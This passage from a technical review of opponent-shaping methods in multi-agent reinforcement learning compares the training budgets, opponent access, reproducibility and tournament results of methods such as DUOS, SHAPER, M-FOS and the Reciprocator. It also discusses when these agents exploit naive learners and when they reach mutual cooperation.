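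Larger games also did not always get larger training budgets. M-FOS trained on 8.2 million episodes of the Coin Game, about a fiftieth of the matches it used in the far simpler prisoner's dilemma. The other methods used much more in the Coin Game. DUOS trained on 243,200 lifetimes, or 32 billion steps, not counting its exploiters. SHAPER trained on 12 million lifetimes, or about 1.6 trillion steps if every candidate network played all 512 parallel games. More training did not guarantee more influence, since DUOS ended up learning almost exactly as a naive learner does.

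A proper test of how sample requirements grow would keep the method fixed, enlarge the game and record how much training the agent needs to reach a set score. The closest experiment is Aghajohari and colleagues' comparison on larger Coin Game boards. M-FOS's failures on those boards suggest that larger games require more samples, but they don't show how quickly the requirement grows, because M-FOS's settings stayed the same on every board.

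### One-off cost and cost per opponent

All the budgets in the table are for training before the agent meets its first real opponent. The agent can then play any number of opponents without further training. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, SHAPER, COALA-PG and DUOS needed no play beyond the 50 matches of each lifetime.

The Reciprocator, by contrast, does all its learning while it faces each opponent. Lee and colleagues gave it 2,048 practice matches for every update, none of which counted towards its score. Over a lifetime, it played about 100,000 practice matches, or 2 million rounds, alongside 1,000 rounds that counted. The number per update follows the original settings of Zhou and colleagues, who used batches of 2,048 games.

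| | Before the first opponent | With each new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 500 million matches | 50 matches |
| COALA-PG | 123 million matches | 50 matches |
| DUOS | 471 million matches | 50 matches |
| Reciprocator | None | 50 matches and about 100,000 practice matches |

By this count, COALA-PG's training uses as much play as the Reciprocator's practice with about 1,200 opponents, and SHAPER's uses as much as its practice with about 4,900. The Reciprocator therefore needs far less play if an agent will meet only a few opponents. If the agent will meet tens of thousands, training in advance takes less play in total, provided that the opponents resemble those in its simulator. A new game or an unfamiliar kind of learner may require another training run.

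A simulated match takes only computing time, while a match with a real opponent takes that opponent's time and usually affects both players' payoffs. In the tournament, the Reciprocator practised against a copy of the opponent's current policy, so the opponent neither took part in the practice nor learned from it. A real opponent would have to hand over its policy or keep it unchanged for 2,048 matches to allow the same practice.

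Ordinary training can often meet that second condition. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, both players learned from the same batches, so the Reciprocator needed no separate practice matches. Policy gradient learners often play many games between updates, so two such learners would produce the necessary data during normal training. Practice matches add to the sample count mainly when the opponent updates after every match, as it did in the tournament.

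The distinction between samples used for training and samples used to influence one opponent also changes the meaning of a comparison by Zhou and colleagues. They report that, in the Coin Game, the Reciprocator leads a naive learner to mutually beneficial behaviour with a fraction of the samples that M-FOS uses. Their learning curve for the Reciprocator shows the samples it uses to influence one opponent, while the curve for M-FOS shows its training, which it would not have to repeat for the next naive learner.

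The episodes in that comparison may also differ in size. The plot counts each M-FOS lifetime as 16 episodes, but a Reciprocator episode is a batch of 2,048 games of 32 steps, or 65,536 steps. If M-FOS kept its original 512 games of 16 steps, one of its lifetimes has 131,072 steps, which is twice as many as a Reciprocator episode rather than 16 times as many. Lee and colleagues say the Reciprocator takes about 25 episodes, or 1.6 million steps, to affect the naive learner. M-FOS's original training budget of 131 million steps would then equal the Reciprocator's play with only about 80 opponents.

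Methods that model the opponent can also need many games per opponent. POLA with a fitted model played 400,000 real games between updates, about 200 times as many as the Reciprocator. An agent can need far fewer if it has other information, as LOLA-OM did in the tournament. It had no advance training or practice matches, and fitted its model of the opponent to the moves in the 50 matches that counted. It could learn from so little play because it had the opponent's payoff table and assumed a naive learning step, so it could calculate values that the Reciprocator had to estimate by playing.

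## What each method knows about the other agent, and how the methods compare in one tournament

LOLA-OM shows that information can replace samples, so comparing methods requires specifying what information each agent receives. Lee and colleagues list this information for nine methods, then have the methods play one another in up to five games.

### What each method receives

The table combines their list for the matrix games with information from the original papers. "Given" means the tournament program supplies the information, and "fitted" means the agent estimates it from the opponent's moves. The last column shows whether training repeatedly restarts the opponents. M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that takes moves as input instead of policies. LOQA and Advantage Alignment were not in the tournament, so their rows describe the information they use during training.

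| Method | Own history | Opponent's actions | Opponent's policy | Opponent's payoffs | Assumed learning rule | Resets in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | Every round | Observed | No | No | None | Yes |
| COALA-PG | Every round | Observed | No | No | None | Yes |
| DUOS | Last match, plus a running memory | Observed | No | No | None | Yes |
| M-FOS-H | Last match | Observed | No | No | None | Yes |
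| M-FOS | None | No | Given | No | None | Yes |
| Naive learner | None | No | Given | No | None | No |
| Reciprocator | Practice matches only | In practice | Given | Given | None | No |
| LOLA-OM | Last match | Observed | Fitted | Given | Naive step | No |
| POLA-OM | Last match | Observed | Fitted | Given | Naive step | No |
| LOQA | Training games | Observed | Modelled from Q-values | Rewards and critic | None, but moves follow Q-values | No |
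| Advantage Alignment | Training games | Observed | No | Rewards | Learns to raise its return, and moves follow Q-values | No |

Seven of the nine tournament methods assume no particular learning rule for the opponent. Three of those seven (M-FOS, the naive learner and the Reciprocator) still receive the opponent's policy after every match. The Reciprocator also receives the opponent's payoffs, as does LOLA-OM, which has to estimate the opponent's policy.

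The Reciprocator's original design requires the other players' actions and rewards but not their policies. The tournament provides more than that, since it supplies the other player's policy for the practice matches. Zhou and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma round robin also used more than the design requires, because the exact formula for a player's return takes both players' policies as inputs. Only their experiments with sampled play tested the Reciprocator with only the access its design requires.

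A method's access can also differ between games. M-FOS sees the opponent's policy in the matrix games, but in the Coin Game it sees both players' latest rewards instead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* presents the method as needing no access to the opponent's rewards, but this is true only in the matrix games. The Reciprocator also no longer sees the opponent's policy in the Coin Game, though it still receives the opponent's actions and rewards at every step.

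SHAPER, COALA-PG, DUOS and M-FOS-H have to infer the opponent's policy from its moves. DUOS estimates the opponent's chance of cooperating in a given situation as (c + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of rounds that began in that situation and c is the number of those rounds in which the opponent cooperated. Four cooperations in five rounds give 71%, and a situation that never came up gives 50%. These estimates are rough because a match has only 20 rounds. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from five rounds is off by about 13 percentage points on average.

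M-FOS receives the same probabilities exactly, though they describe the match that has just ended. But SHAPER and COALA-PG choose moves from a long memory, which five probabilities cannot fully describe, so their opponents receive a memory-one approximation.

The table understates how much information trained agents have about their opponents' payoffs. SHAPER trained separately on each game, against learners with the same payoffs as its later opponents, so its network could encode information about those payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt are also symmetric, so an agent with its own payoff table effectively has its opponent's as well. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about games in which the opponent's payoffs are really private.

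Every method in the tournament restarted its opponents in training or received privileged information in the matrix games. The four that need no privileged information during play all restarted their opponents. The in-context learners of Weis and colleagues, which were not in the tournament, come close to avoiding both requirements.

### Reproducing the methods

Lee and colleagues compared most of their versions of the methods with published results before admitting them to the tournament, because a tournament is only informative if its entrants behave as their designers intended. They set the pass marks in advance, except in one extra test of COALA-PG. A seed here means one independent training run.

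| Method | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | Shaping in the prisoner's dilemma, on at least 5 of 8 seeds | Published formula 0 of 8, released code 8 of 8 | Entered with the released code |
| LOQA | Published policy in the prisoner's dilemma, on at least 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the code's | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment | Published policy in the prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 6 | Excluded |
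| SHAPER | At least 3.15 per round in the prisoner's dilemma | 2.97 on average, with 1 of 3 seeds passing | Entered with a warning |
| COALA-PG | Shaping naive learners, and cooperating in a mixed group | Passed the first, failed the second | Entered in the prisoner's dilemma only |
| M-FOS | Published Coin Game scores, on at least 2 of 3 seeds | 2 of 3, with higher scores than published | Entered with a warning |

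The exact versions of LOLA and POLA matched their published results.

The Reciprocator's result means that its published formula and its released program are not equivalent. The evidence that rewarding reciprocity works therefore comes from a program that differs in some way from the formula used to explain the idea. For M-FOS, SHAPER and LOQA, the paper and the released code also differ in at least one setting. M-FOS earned 0.134 per round against a naive learner in matching pennies with the learning rate printed in its paper. With the rate in its code, which is ten times higher, it earned 0.194, close to the published 0.20.

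The six failed runs of Advantage Alignment are weaker evidence against the method than six independent failures would be, because one missing detail could explain them all. No code is available for its prisoner's dilemma experiment, and Duque and colleagues do not report the payoffs they used. Lee and colleagues first adapted code written for other games, but this did not reproduce the result. They then rebuilt the method on LOQA's code, which was itself unreliable, and ran three seeds with each of two sets of payoffs. However, Duque and colleagues reported a policy close to tit-for-tat across ten seeds, so a correct reconstruction should have succeeded in more than one of the six runs.

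LOQA's result is harder to attribute to missing information, because its code is public. But the paper by Aghajohari and colleagues gives conflicting numbers of training updates for this experiment, 4,500 in the text and 7,000 in the figure caption.

The original SHAPER experiments used lifetimes of 100 matches with 100 rounds each. A SHAPER agent trained in that format earned 3.63 per round in it, but only 2.67 in the shorter tournament format. The pass mark of 3.15 is halfway between these scores, so training in the shorter format had to recover half of the loss. It recovered about 30%, so the tournament may underestimate SHAPER in this game.

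The tournament excludes LOQA and Advantage Alignment, so the Reciprocator is its only method that learns from the opponent's rewards by estimating the opponent's Q-values or advantages. The results therefore cannot show how these methods would have done as a group.

### Design and scoring

Each game has its own tournament, in which every method plays every other. In the four matrix games, a lifetime has 50 matches of 20 rounds. For each method trained in advance, Lee and colleagues entered three or five separately trained copies, and each pair of copies played 128 lifetimes. In the Coin Game, a lifetime has 16 episodes of 16 steps.

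Only DUOS, SHAPER, M-FOS and the naive learner played all five games, so only these four have an overall rank. DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned on the prisoner's dilemma, while M-FOS and SHAPER trained on each game.

A method's score is its average reward per round, or per step in the Coin Game. Every opponent counts equally, and play between copies does not count. Because the games have different payoffs, Lee and colleagues convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1:

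normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

where the lowest and highest scores are those of the methods in the same tournament. In Chicken, for example, DUOS scored 1.52, the worst method 1.34 and the best 1.56. DUOS's normalised score is therefore 0.18/0.22, or about 0.8. The overall score is the plain average over the five games.

The best method in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however close their scores are. In Chicken, where payoffs range from 0 to 4, all seven methods scored within 0.22 points of one another. Chicken counts as much as the prisoner's dilemma, where the scores differed by up to 0.64.

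### Results

The table gives normalised scores, with each method's place in brackets.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Five-game mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.83 (3rd) | 0.73 (5th) | 0.68 (3rd) | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 (3rd) | 1.00 (1st) | 0.03 (5th) | 0.90 (3rd) | 1.00 (1st) | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 (4th) | 0.65 (5th) | 0.00 (7th) | 1.00 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.614 |
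| Naive learner | 0.15 (8th) | 0.00 (7th) | 0.87 (2nd) | 0.64 (6th) | 0.30 (4th) | 0.391 |
| LOLA-OM | 0.66 (2nd) | 0.35 (6th) | 0.69 (4th) | 0.87 (4th) | – | – |
| POLA-OM | 0.39 (5th) | 0.71 (4th) | 0.01 (6th) | 0.93 (2nd) | – | – |
| M-FOS-H | 0.29 (6th) | 0.75 (3rd) | – | – | – | – |
| Reciprocator | 0.16 (7th) | – | 1.00 (1st) | 0.00 (7th) | 0.00 (5th) | – |
| COALA-PG | 0.00 (9th) | – | – | – | – | – |

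DUOS came first overall with 0.815 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.85), ahead of SHAPER with 0.713 (0.64 to 0.78). These intervals reflect only the differences between training runs. DUOS won only one game but never scored below 0.68. SHAPER won two games, but its low score in Chicken kept it from the overall lead.

The Reciprocator had the most uneven results. It came first in Chicken, last in Stag Hunt and the Coin Game, and seventh of nine in the prisoner's dilemma. It has no overall rank because it did not play matching pennies. Its normalised scores average 0.29 over the four games it played, compared with 0.49 for the naive learner in the same games.

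This differs from the round robin of Zhou and colleagues, where the Reciprocator averaged about −1.05 per round against the other four methods and the naive learner averaged −1.44. In the tournament's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator and the naive learner both averaged 1.64. The two competitions had different entrants and the agents learned in different ways, so neither result refutes the other. But the tournament shows that the Reciprocator's advantage over ordinary learning doesn't hold in general.

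### Play between copies

Lee and colleagues ranked self-play separately. Matching pennies does not count here, because one copy's gain is always the other's loss.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Four-game mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.971 |
| Reciprocator | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.595 |
| Naive learner | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.470 |
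| M-FOS | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.456 |
| SHAPER | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.332 |

The Reciprocator came second. Its second-best score in the prisoner's dilemma fits its design, since two agents rewarded for reciprocity have a reason to return each other's cooperation. In Stag Hunt, its copies did worse than copies of any other method.

The normalised scores again don't show how well the agents did in absolute terms. DUOS's top score in the Coin Game corresponds to only 0.014 points per step, compared with an average of zero for two players that take every coin. None of the five methods in the table produced much cooperation in that game.

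The self-play ranking also depends on which opponents each method trained against. DUOS trained partly against copies of itself and shared credit with them, whereas the tournament versions of M-FOS and SHAPER trained only against naive learners. Lee and colleagues also tested M-FOS agents from the self-play curriculum outside the tournament. On the same scale, those agents would have scored 1.03 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1.25 in the Coin Game, higher than DUOS in both.

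### How far to trust the ranking

Lee and colleagues designed the winning method, the tournament and the scoring. Some of their choices worked against DUOS, such as entering it in two games with a rule learned on a different game. They also published every pairwise score, so readers can check how robust the ranking is.

The ranking depends heavily on which methods enter. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to Chicken and Stag Hunt after calculating the first results. In Chicken, this moved DUOS from first to third and the Reciprocator from third to first. This was the Reciprocator's only win, although its own score fell from 1.70 to 1.56. SHAPER keeps driving straight, which lowers a stubborn opponent's score more than the score of one that gives way.

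A higher score can come with a lower rank. In the Chicken tournament without SHAPER, DUOS scored 2.11 with the rule trained on Chicken and 1.81 with the rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma. But it came third with the Chicken rule and first with the other, because the Chicken rule gave way to M-FOS and POLA-OM and raised their scores by more than its own.

The Reciprocator affects the overall result in a similar way. It scored 2.76 in Stag Hunt, far below the others' 3.34 to 3.67. This stretched the scale, so every other method received a normalised score of at least 0.64. Recalculating the averages from the published pairwise scores without the Reciprocator puts DUOS level with the naive learner at the bottom of Stag Hunt, and DUOS's normalised score in that game drops from 0.73 to about zero. Over all five games, SHAPER then has about 0.66 and DUOS about 0.64.

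DUOS's lead over SHAPER is thus too fragile to show which method is better overall. DUOS's first place in the prisoner's dilemma is much more secure, since it stays first no matter which single opponent is removed. It also came first when lifetimes had only 10 matches instead of 50.

The tournament format put the Reciprocator at a disadvantage in the Coin Game. It needs about 25 episodes to noticeably change a naive learner's behaviour, but a lifetime had only 16. It came last, which shows that it is slow but doesn't show whether it would succeed with more time. Leaving it out does not change the order of the other four methods in that game.

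Lee and colleagues also could not confirm the Reciprocator's effect in longer Coin Game runs. Naive learners paired with a Reciprocator took coins of their own colour 62% of the time. In two control runs without a Reciprocator, they did so 47% and 53% of the time, and the second figure exceeded the 52% limit the researchers had set for controls. The 62% was still higher than either control figure, but two control runs are too few to measure chance variation.

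The Reciprocator may have had a further disadvantage in the matrix games. Lee and colleagues adjusted POLA-OM's step sizes to the range of payoffs in each game, but kept the Reciprocator's reward weight at 5. On the tournament's payoff scale, a player's cooperation is worth 3 or 4 points to the other player, instead of 2 originally. The formula for the reciprocal reward multiplies two influences, so the reward could be between two and four times as large as in the original experiments, unless the released code corrects for this.

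COALA-PG's last place in the prisoner's dilemma is even weaker evidence about the method. The entrant had trained only to shape naive learners, in lifetimes of 20 matches with 10 rounds each, and then played 50 matches of 20 rounds against mostly unfamiliar opponents. It lacked the mixed-group training that Meulemans and colleagues used to obtain cooperation.

### Whether more access bought better scores

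The comparison between M-FOS and M-FOS-H is the closest to a controlled test. Both choose a new policy after each match, but M-FOS takes the opponent's exact policy as input, while M-FOS-H takes only the 20 rounds just played. Access to the policy helped moderately in the prisoner's dilemma, where M-FOS scored 1.91 and M-FOS-H 1.73, but not in matching pennies, where they scored 0.01 and 0.04. The comparison is still imperfect because M-FOS-H also has a different network and there are no published results to check it against.

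The wider results show no consistent benefit from privileged information either, and how a method uses its information evidently matters more than how much it has. In matching pennies, SHAPER, DUOS and M-FOS-H took the top three places, and they were the only entrants without privileged information. In Chicken, the top two methods both received the opponent's policy, but one of them was the naive learner, which does not try to influence other agents. In Stag Hunt, M-FOS and POLA-OM came first and second with privileged information, but the Reciprocator had the most and came last.

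Practice against the actual opponent may help a method more than seeing the opponent's policy, but it is also the access a real opponent is least likely to grant. In the round robin of *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS trained separately against each method it faced. It averaged −0.64 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, and the next best method averaged −1.42. M-FOS also had the highest average in the round robin of Zhou and colleagues, where it could again practise on its opponents. It came fourth in the tournament of Lee and colleagues, where it had practised only on naive learners. The lack of practice against its actual opponents would explain the drop, though the payoffs and opponents also differ between these experiments.

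Access to privileged information clearly affected how much preparation each method needed. LOLA-OM had this information and needed no advance training, while SHAPER lacked it and relied on long training. Their average normalised scores over the four matrix games were almost identical, at 0.642 for LOLA-OM and 0.641 for SHAPER.

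## Mutual benefit or exploitation

A tournament score counts only an agent's own reward, so an agent can score well either by helping its partners or by exploiting them. DUOS did both in the prisoner's dilemma. It earned 2.93 per round with copies of itself, close to the 3 each agent gets from mutual cooperation. Against a naive learner, it earned 3.96 while the learner earned 0.90, less than the 1 each agent gets from mutual defection.

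Zhou and colleagues object to this kind of result, arguing that agents with advanced shaping abilities readily exploit agents with simpler learning rules or less computing power, which could widen existing gaps in resources. Meulemans and colleagues, like Weis and colleagues, see a use for the same ability, because in their account the pressure to extort leads equally capable agents to cooperate.

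### How far a shaper can push a learner

Extortion is limited because the other player can defect. On the original payoff scale, a player that always defects earns at least −2 per round, so a player that finds its best reply never earns less. If one player always cooperates and the extortioner defects in a fraction d of rounds, the extortioner earns −1 + d per round and the cooperator −1 − 2d. At d = 1/2 the cooperator earns −2 and would do just as well by always defecting, so the extortioner can earn at most −0.5. On the tournament's scale, the same calculation gives 4.33 for the extortioner and 1 for the cooperator.

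A learner can end up below this limit because it does not find its best reply immediately. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, M-FOS earned −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which earned −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortionate policy and defection, and the learner's small updates never caught up. A tougher opponent was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and took 1,000 gradient steps towards the best reply. Against this opponent, M-FOS settled close to Press and Dyson's extortion formula and earned −0.71.

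The harm to the naive learner varies between experiments. When a genetic algorithm trained M-FOS, M-FOS scored −0.75 and the learner −1.69. Zhou and colleagues obtained −0.65 and −1.88, while Lee and colleagues, using the original payoffs, obtained about −0.48 and −2.17. Two naive learners earn −1.98 each against each other, so the learner did slightly better against M-FOS in the first two experiments and worse in the third.

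### What naive learners earned in the tournament

In the tournament, eight methods can be compared by their scores against the same naive learner. These scores use the other payoff scale, with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| Method | Its reward per round | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA-OM | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
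| M-FOS-H | 3.13 | 1.83 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 |

DUOS earned the most, and the learner earned the least against it. In the last match DUOS earned 4.39 per round, above the extortion limit, and the two players' cooperation rates imply that the learner earned about 0.57. In the frozen-policy control, where the learner mostly defected, the learner averaged 1.15 over the lifetime. Learning to cooperate with DUOS therefore lowered the learner's payoff by about a quarter of a point per round.

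LOLA-OM came closest to mutual benefit. It earned almost as much as it would have under mutual cooperation, and the learner earned more with it than with any other method. Like LOLA-OM, POLA-OM assumes that its opponent will take one naive step, but the learner earned less than half as much with it. Exploitation therefore does not require a long planning horizon, and a shaper can gain from a naive learner without exploiting it.

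Whether a shaper exploits its partner also depends on the game. In Stag Hunt, a player earns 4 if both hunt stag and at most 3 by hunting hare, so a shaper gains nothing by betraying a partner that hunts stag. M-FOS trained on that game earned 3.93 against the naive learner, and the learner earned 3.94.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports the same contrast with a single method. In its prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, compared with 1 each for two naive learners. In Stag Hunt, each player earned 3.96, compared with 1.30 without a shaper. The experimenters then changed only the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff, and every run ended in cooperation. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because the shaper then cooperated while the opponent defected.

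These results support Zhou and colleagues' concern about purely self-interested shapers in social dilemmas. They also show that designers can give a shaping algorithm a different objective, so the exploitation comes partly from the objective they choose.

### Whether extortion leads to cooperation

Research on evolving populations, in which successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation, also suggests that extortion can lead to cooperation. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, 2012) found that extortion can catalyze cooperation in reasonably large populations but is not the stable outcome of selection. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (2014) compares extortioners to a Trojan horse because they can arise by chance among defectors, after which cooperators can survive too. In both accounts, extortion helps a population move away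 from defection and then gives way to other strategies.

Extortion can persist when two separate populations evolve against each other. Hilbe found that it then benefits the population that evolves more slowly. A trained shaper facing a naive learner is in a similar position to the slower population, since the shaper's way of playing or learning stays fixed while the learner adapts.

People also yield to extortion. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), each participant played a long series of rounds with a computer program that was either extortionate or generous. Participants in both groups became more cooperative over time and reached a similar level of cooperation, but the extortionate program scored higher than the generous one.

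The argument for equals also depends on their continuing to learn from each other. In the tournament, M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG had all trained to shape naive learners, and none had trained with the others. When they met in the prisoner's dilemma, every score was between 1.18 and 1.42, much closer to mutual defection than to mutual cooperation. Their ability to extort did not lead to cooperation within 50 matches.

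Mutual pressure can also fail to produce cooperation. In the version of Chicken where each player loses 100 points in a crash, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 points per round because each kept driving straight to make the other swerve. Unlike an extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma, a driver who never swerves does not reward the other player for cooperating.

Even where the mechanism works, it does not protect weaker partners. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained in mixed groups cooperated with one another but extorted naive learners. Exploitation can still leave the weaker side better off than the alternatives. In a two-player version of Cleanup where agents can temporarily freeze each other, COALA-PG agents left more of the cleaning to naive learners. But the naive learners earned more with them than with agents trained by the other methods tested, partly because the players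 froze each other less often.

The two views are therefore compatible. Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues explain how capable agents can learn to cooperate, while Zhou and colleagues are concerned about what those agents do to everyone else. In Weis and colleagues' training pool, fixed random policies were enough to start the process, so the pressure to extort can arise without real victims. But an agent trained this way may keep the ability to extort, so a designer would have to test how it treats a simple learner.

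### Whether the Reciprocator resists exploitation

Zhou and colleagues present the Reciprocator as an agent that neither exploits others nor lets them exploit it. In their exact-gradient round robin, it lost only slightly to M-FOS, scoring −1.06 to M-FOS's −0.98.

In the tournament, however, the Reciprocator earned 1.55 against M-FOS, which earned 2.61, and 1.82 against DUOS, which earned 2.53. As a share of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, the gap between the Reciprocator and M-FOS was 8% in the original experiment and 53% in the tournament. The two games differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but the change is large.

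The Reciprocator also earned less than each of its other six opponents, including the naive learner, which it had slightly outscored in the original round robin. A weakness to sophisticated manipulation would not explain the loss to the naive learner. M-FOS had not trained against the Reciprocator in the tournament, so it should also have been less able to exploit it there.

The format is the most likely cause. The Reciprocator gets only about 50 updates in a lifetime, and its score includes the early matches, before it has learned to retaliate. It estimates its updates from sampled games, while the naive learner follows an exact gradient in large steps and M-FOS can choose a new policy after every match. A fast opponent can therefore profit from defection for several matches before the Reciprocator responds. Zhou and colleagues also found cooperation less stable with sampled play than with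 exact gradients.

A difference in code version is a weaker explanation. The released program passed Lee and colleagues' shaping check, so the entrant was capable of shaping, but the released program may not be the version that produced the exact-gradient scores.

The payoffs may also have contributed, because the tournament's scale makes defecting on a cooperator more tempting. The unadjusted reward weight probably made the reciprocal reward too strong. But a stronger reward encourages punishment as well as repayment, so it is hard to predict whether this made the agent easier to exploit.

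No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. So far, the evidence for resistance to exploitation comes from exact gradients and does not extend to short lifetimes with sampled play. The Reciprocator received a smaller share of the gains, but it still earned more against every opponent than it would have under mutual defection.

### Measuring exploitability

Results against a fixed list of opponents can miss a weakness that none of them happens to find. The fresh exploiters that Lee and colleagues trained against DUOS are a more direct test. Their measure is

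exploitability = exploiter's return − reference strategy's return,

where both returns come from playing the same rule. The reference is a random choice between heads and tails in matching pennies, and tit-for-tat in the other games.

The exploiter trains for 300 rounds of an evolution strategy and is then scored on 1,024 new lifetimes. It is separate from the exploiters used to train DUOS, so DUOS cannot do well merely by having learned to beat familiar opponents.

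A random player in matching pennies earns zero on average against any opponent, so the fall from 0.376 to 0.144 in that game is a fall in the exploiter's winnings. Training against exploiters also helped DUOS against opponents that had not taken part in the training. Before this training, DUOS lost to M-FOS by 0.02 per round, to SHAPER by 0.09 and to M-FOS-H by 0.20. Afterwards, it beat them by 0.12, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively.

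In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra training had no clear effect. Exploitability fell in only three of five runs, and DUOS's tournament score barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.18. This may be because an exploiter can gain in this game without DUOS losing. For example, an exploiter can beat the tit-for-tat reference by reaching mutual cooperation sooner, which DUOS has no incentive to prevent.

Measured exploitability is also only a lower bound, since a better-trained exploiter might gain more. And a rule with low exploitability can still do badly. In Chicken, the DUOS rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma had an exploitability of 0.020, compared with 0.885 for a rule trained on Chicken itself. The prisoner's dilemma rule was hard to exploit because it refused to give way, but against M-FOS it mostly crashed and earned 0.11 per round. The Chicken rule gave way and earned 0.98, and it also had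 the higher tournament score.

### What to report besides an agent's own return

Exploitability measures how much others can take from an agent. A designer who wants mutual benefit also needs to know how much the agent takes from others, which the pairwise scores can show. The table shows this amount for six methods in the tournament's prisoner's dilemma, excluding games between copies of the same method.

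| Method | Own average | Opponents' average | Lowest opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| LOLA-OM | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 1.61 | 1.36 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 1.35 | 1.04 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 2.39 | 1.93 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | 3.03 | 1.08 |

The Reciprocator and the naive learner earned the same average score, but even the opponent that did worst against the Reciprocator earned 1.93. DUOS has the best average and the lowest score in the last column. The minimum matters because a good average can hide serious harm to one kind of partner.

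The players' combined reward helps identify mutual benefit but is not enough to establish it. In this game, the players together earn 6 points per round when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 when both defect. DUOS and the naive learner earned a high total of 4.86, but the learner received less than a fifth of it.

Each partner's score also needs a baseline, such as its score under mutual defection or when paired with a copy of itself. Without one, a reader cannot distinguish an unequal share of a gain from a loss. The margin between the two partners' scores is a poor substitute. DUOS scored lower than its opponent in six of its eight pairings and still had the highest average, because an agent that cooperates and finishes slightly behind scores more than one that finishes ahead in a round of mutual punishment.

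A designer should report scores with copies separately from scores with independently trained agents and simple learners. DUOS's 2.93 and the naive learner's 0.90 come from the same learning rule, and either number alone would be misleading about how that rule treats others.

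## Larger games, more players and language-model agents

Most results so far come from games in which two players choose between two moves or walk around a small board. Outside the laboratory, learning agents would often face more players, hidden information and goals that take many steps to reach. Two approaches have results in such settings: SHAPER, a meta-game method, and Advantage Alignment, which steers other agents using estimates of what they value.

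### Why the Coin Game is a weak test

An agent needs little memory to play the Coin Game well, although researchers adopted the game as a step up from matrix games. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* tested SHAPER and the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, against naive learners on a 3×3 board. The Good Shepherd averaged 5.44 points per episode and its opponent −4.17, while SHAPER averaged 4.63 and its opponent −3.35.

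An agent can often see from the board what the other player has just done, so it can reciprocate help or harm without remembering it. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent remembers its partner's behaviour, let alone that it knows how the partner learns.

The game's other weakness is that skilled players can stop beginners from learning. Showing each player the board with itself at the centre reduced this problem. The SHAPER paper also recommends checking that a beginner can still learn against a fully trained naive agent.

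### SHAPER in longer grid games

The SHAPER experiments therefore moved to "in the Matrix" games, adapted from Melting Pot, a public suite of multi-agent tests. Two agents walk around an 8×8 grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. Each agent sees only the area near it. Once both hold coins, either can fire a beam at the other to play one round of a matrix game. An agent with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with 25% probability. Both agents then freeze for five steps and see each other's coins before starting again from new positions.

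The table gives average rewards per episode in the prisoner's dilemma version.

| Agent | Its reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Good Shepherd | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Another naive learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER roughly quadrupled both players' rewards. In the ordinary matrix game, the same method had exploited a learning opponent, earning −0.1 per round while the opponent earned −2.8.

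SHAPER achieved this partly by controlling what the learner could pick up. In the first 20 episodes, it took almost all the coins, especially the defect coins. This left the learner with cooperate coins, and it came to prefer them after earning some reward from collecting them. By the end, about 40% of SHAPER's coins and 60% of the learner's were cooperate coins, compared with about 10% for two naive learners. This mechanism differs from tit-for-tat and requires a game in which one player can limit the other's choices.

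The results also give mixed evidence about memory. The Good Shepherd scored slightly higher than M-FOS, which has memory, so SHAPER's lead may come as much from its simpler design as from memory. In the matching pennies version, which is a clearer test, SHAPER earned 0.14, M-FOS 0.11 and the Good Shepherd nothing.

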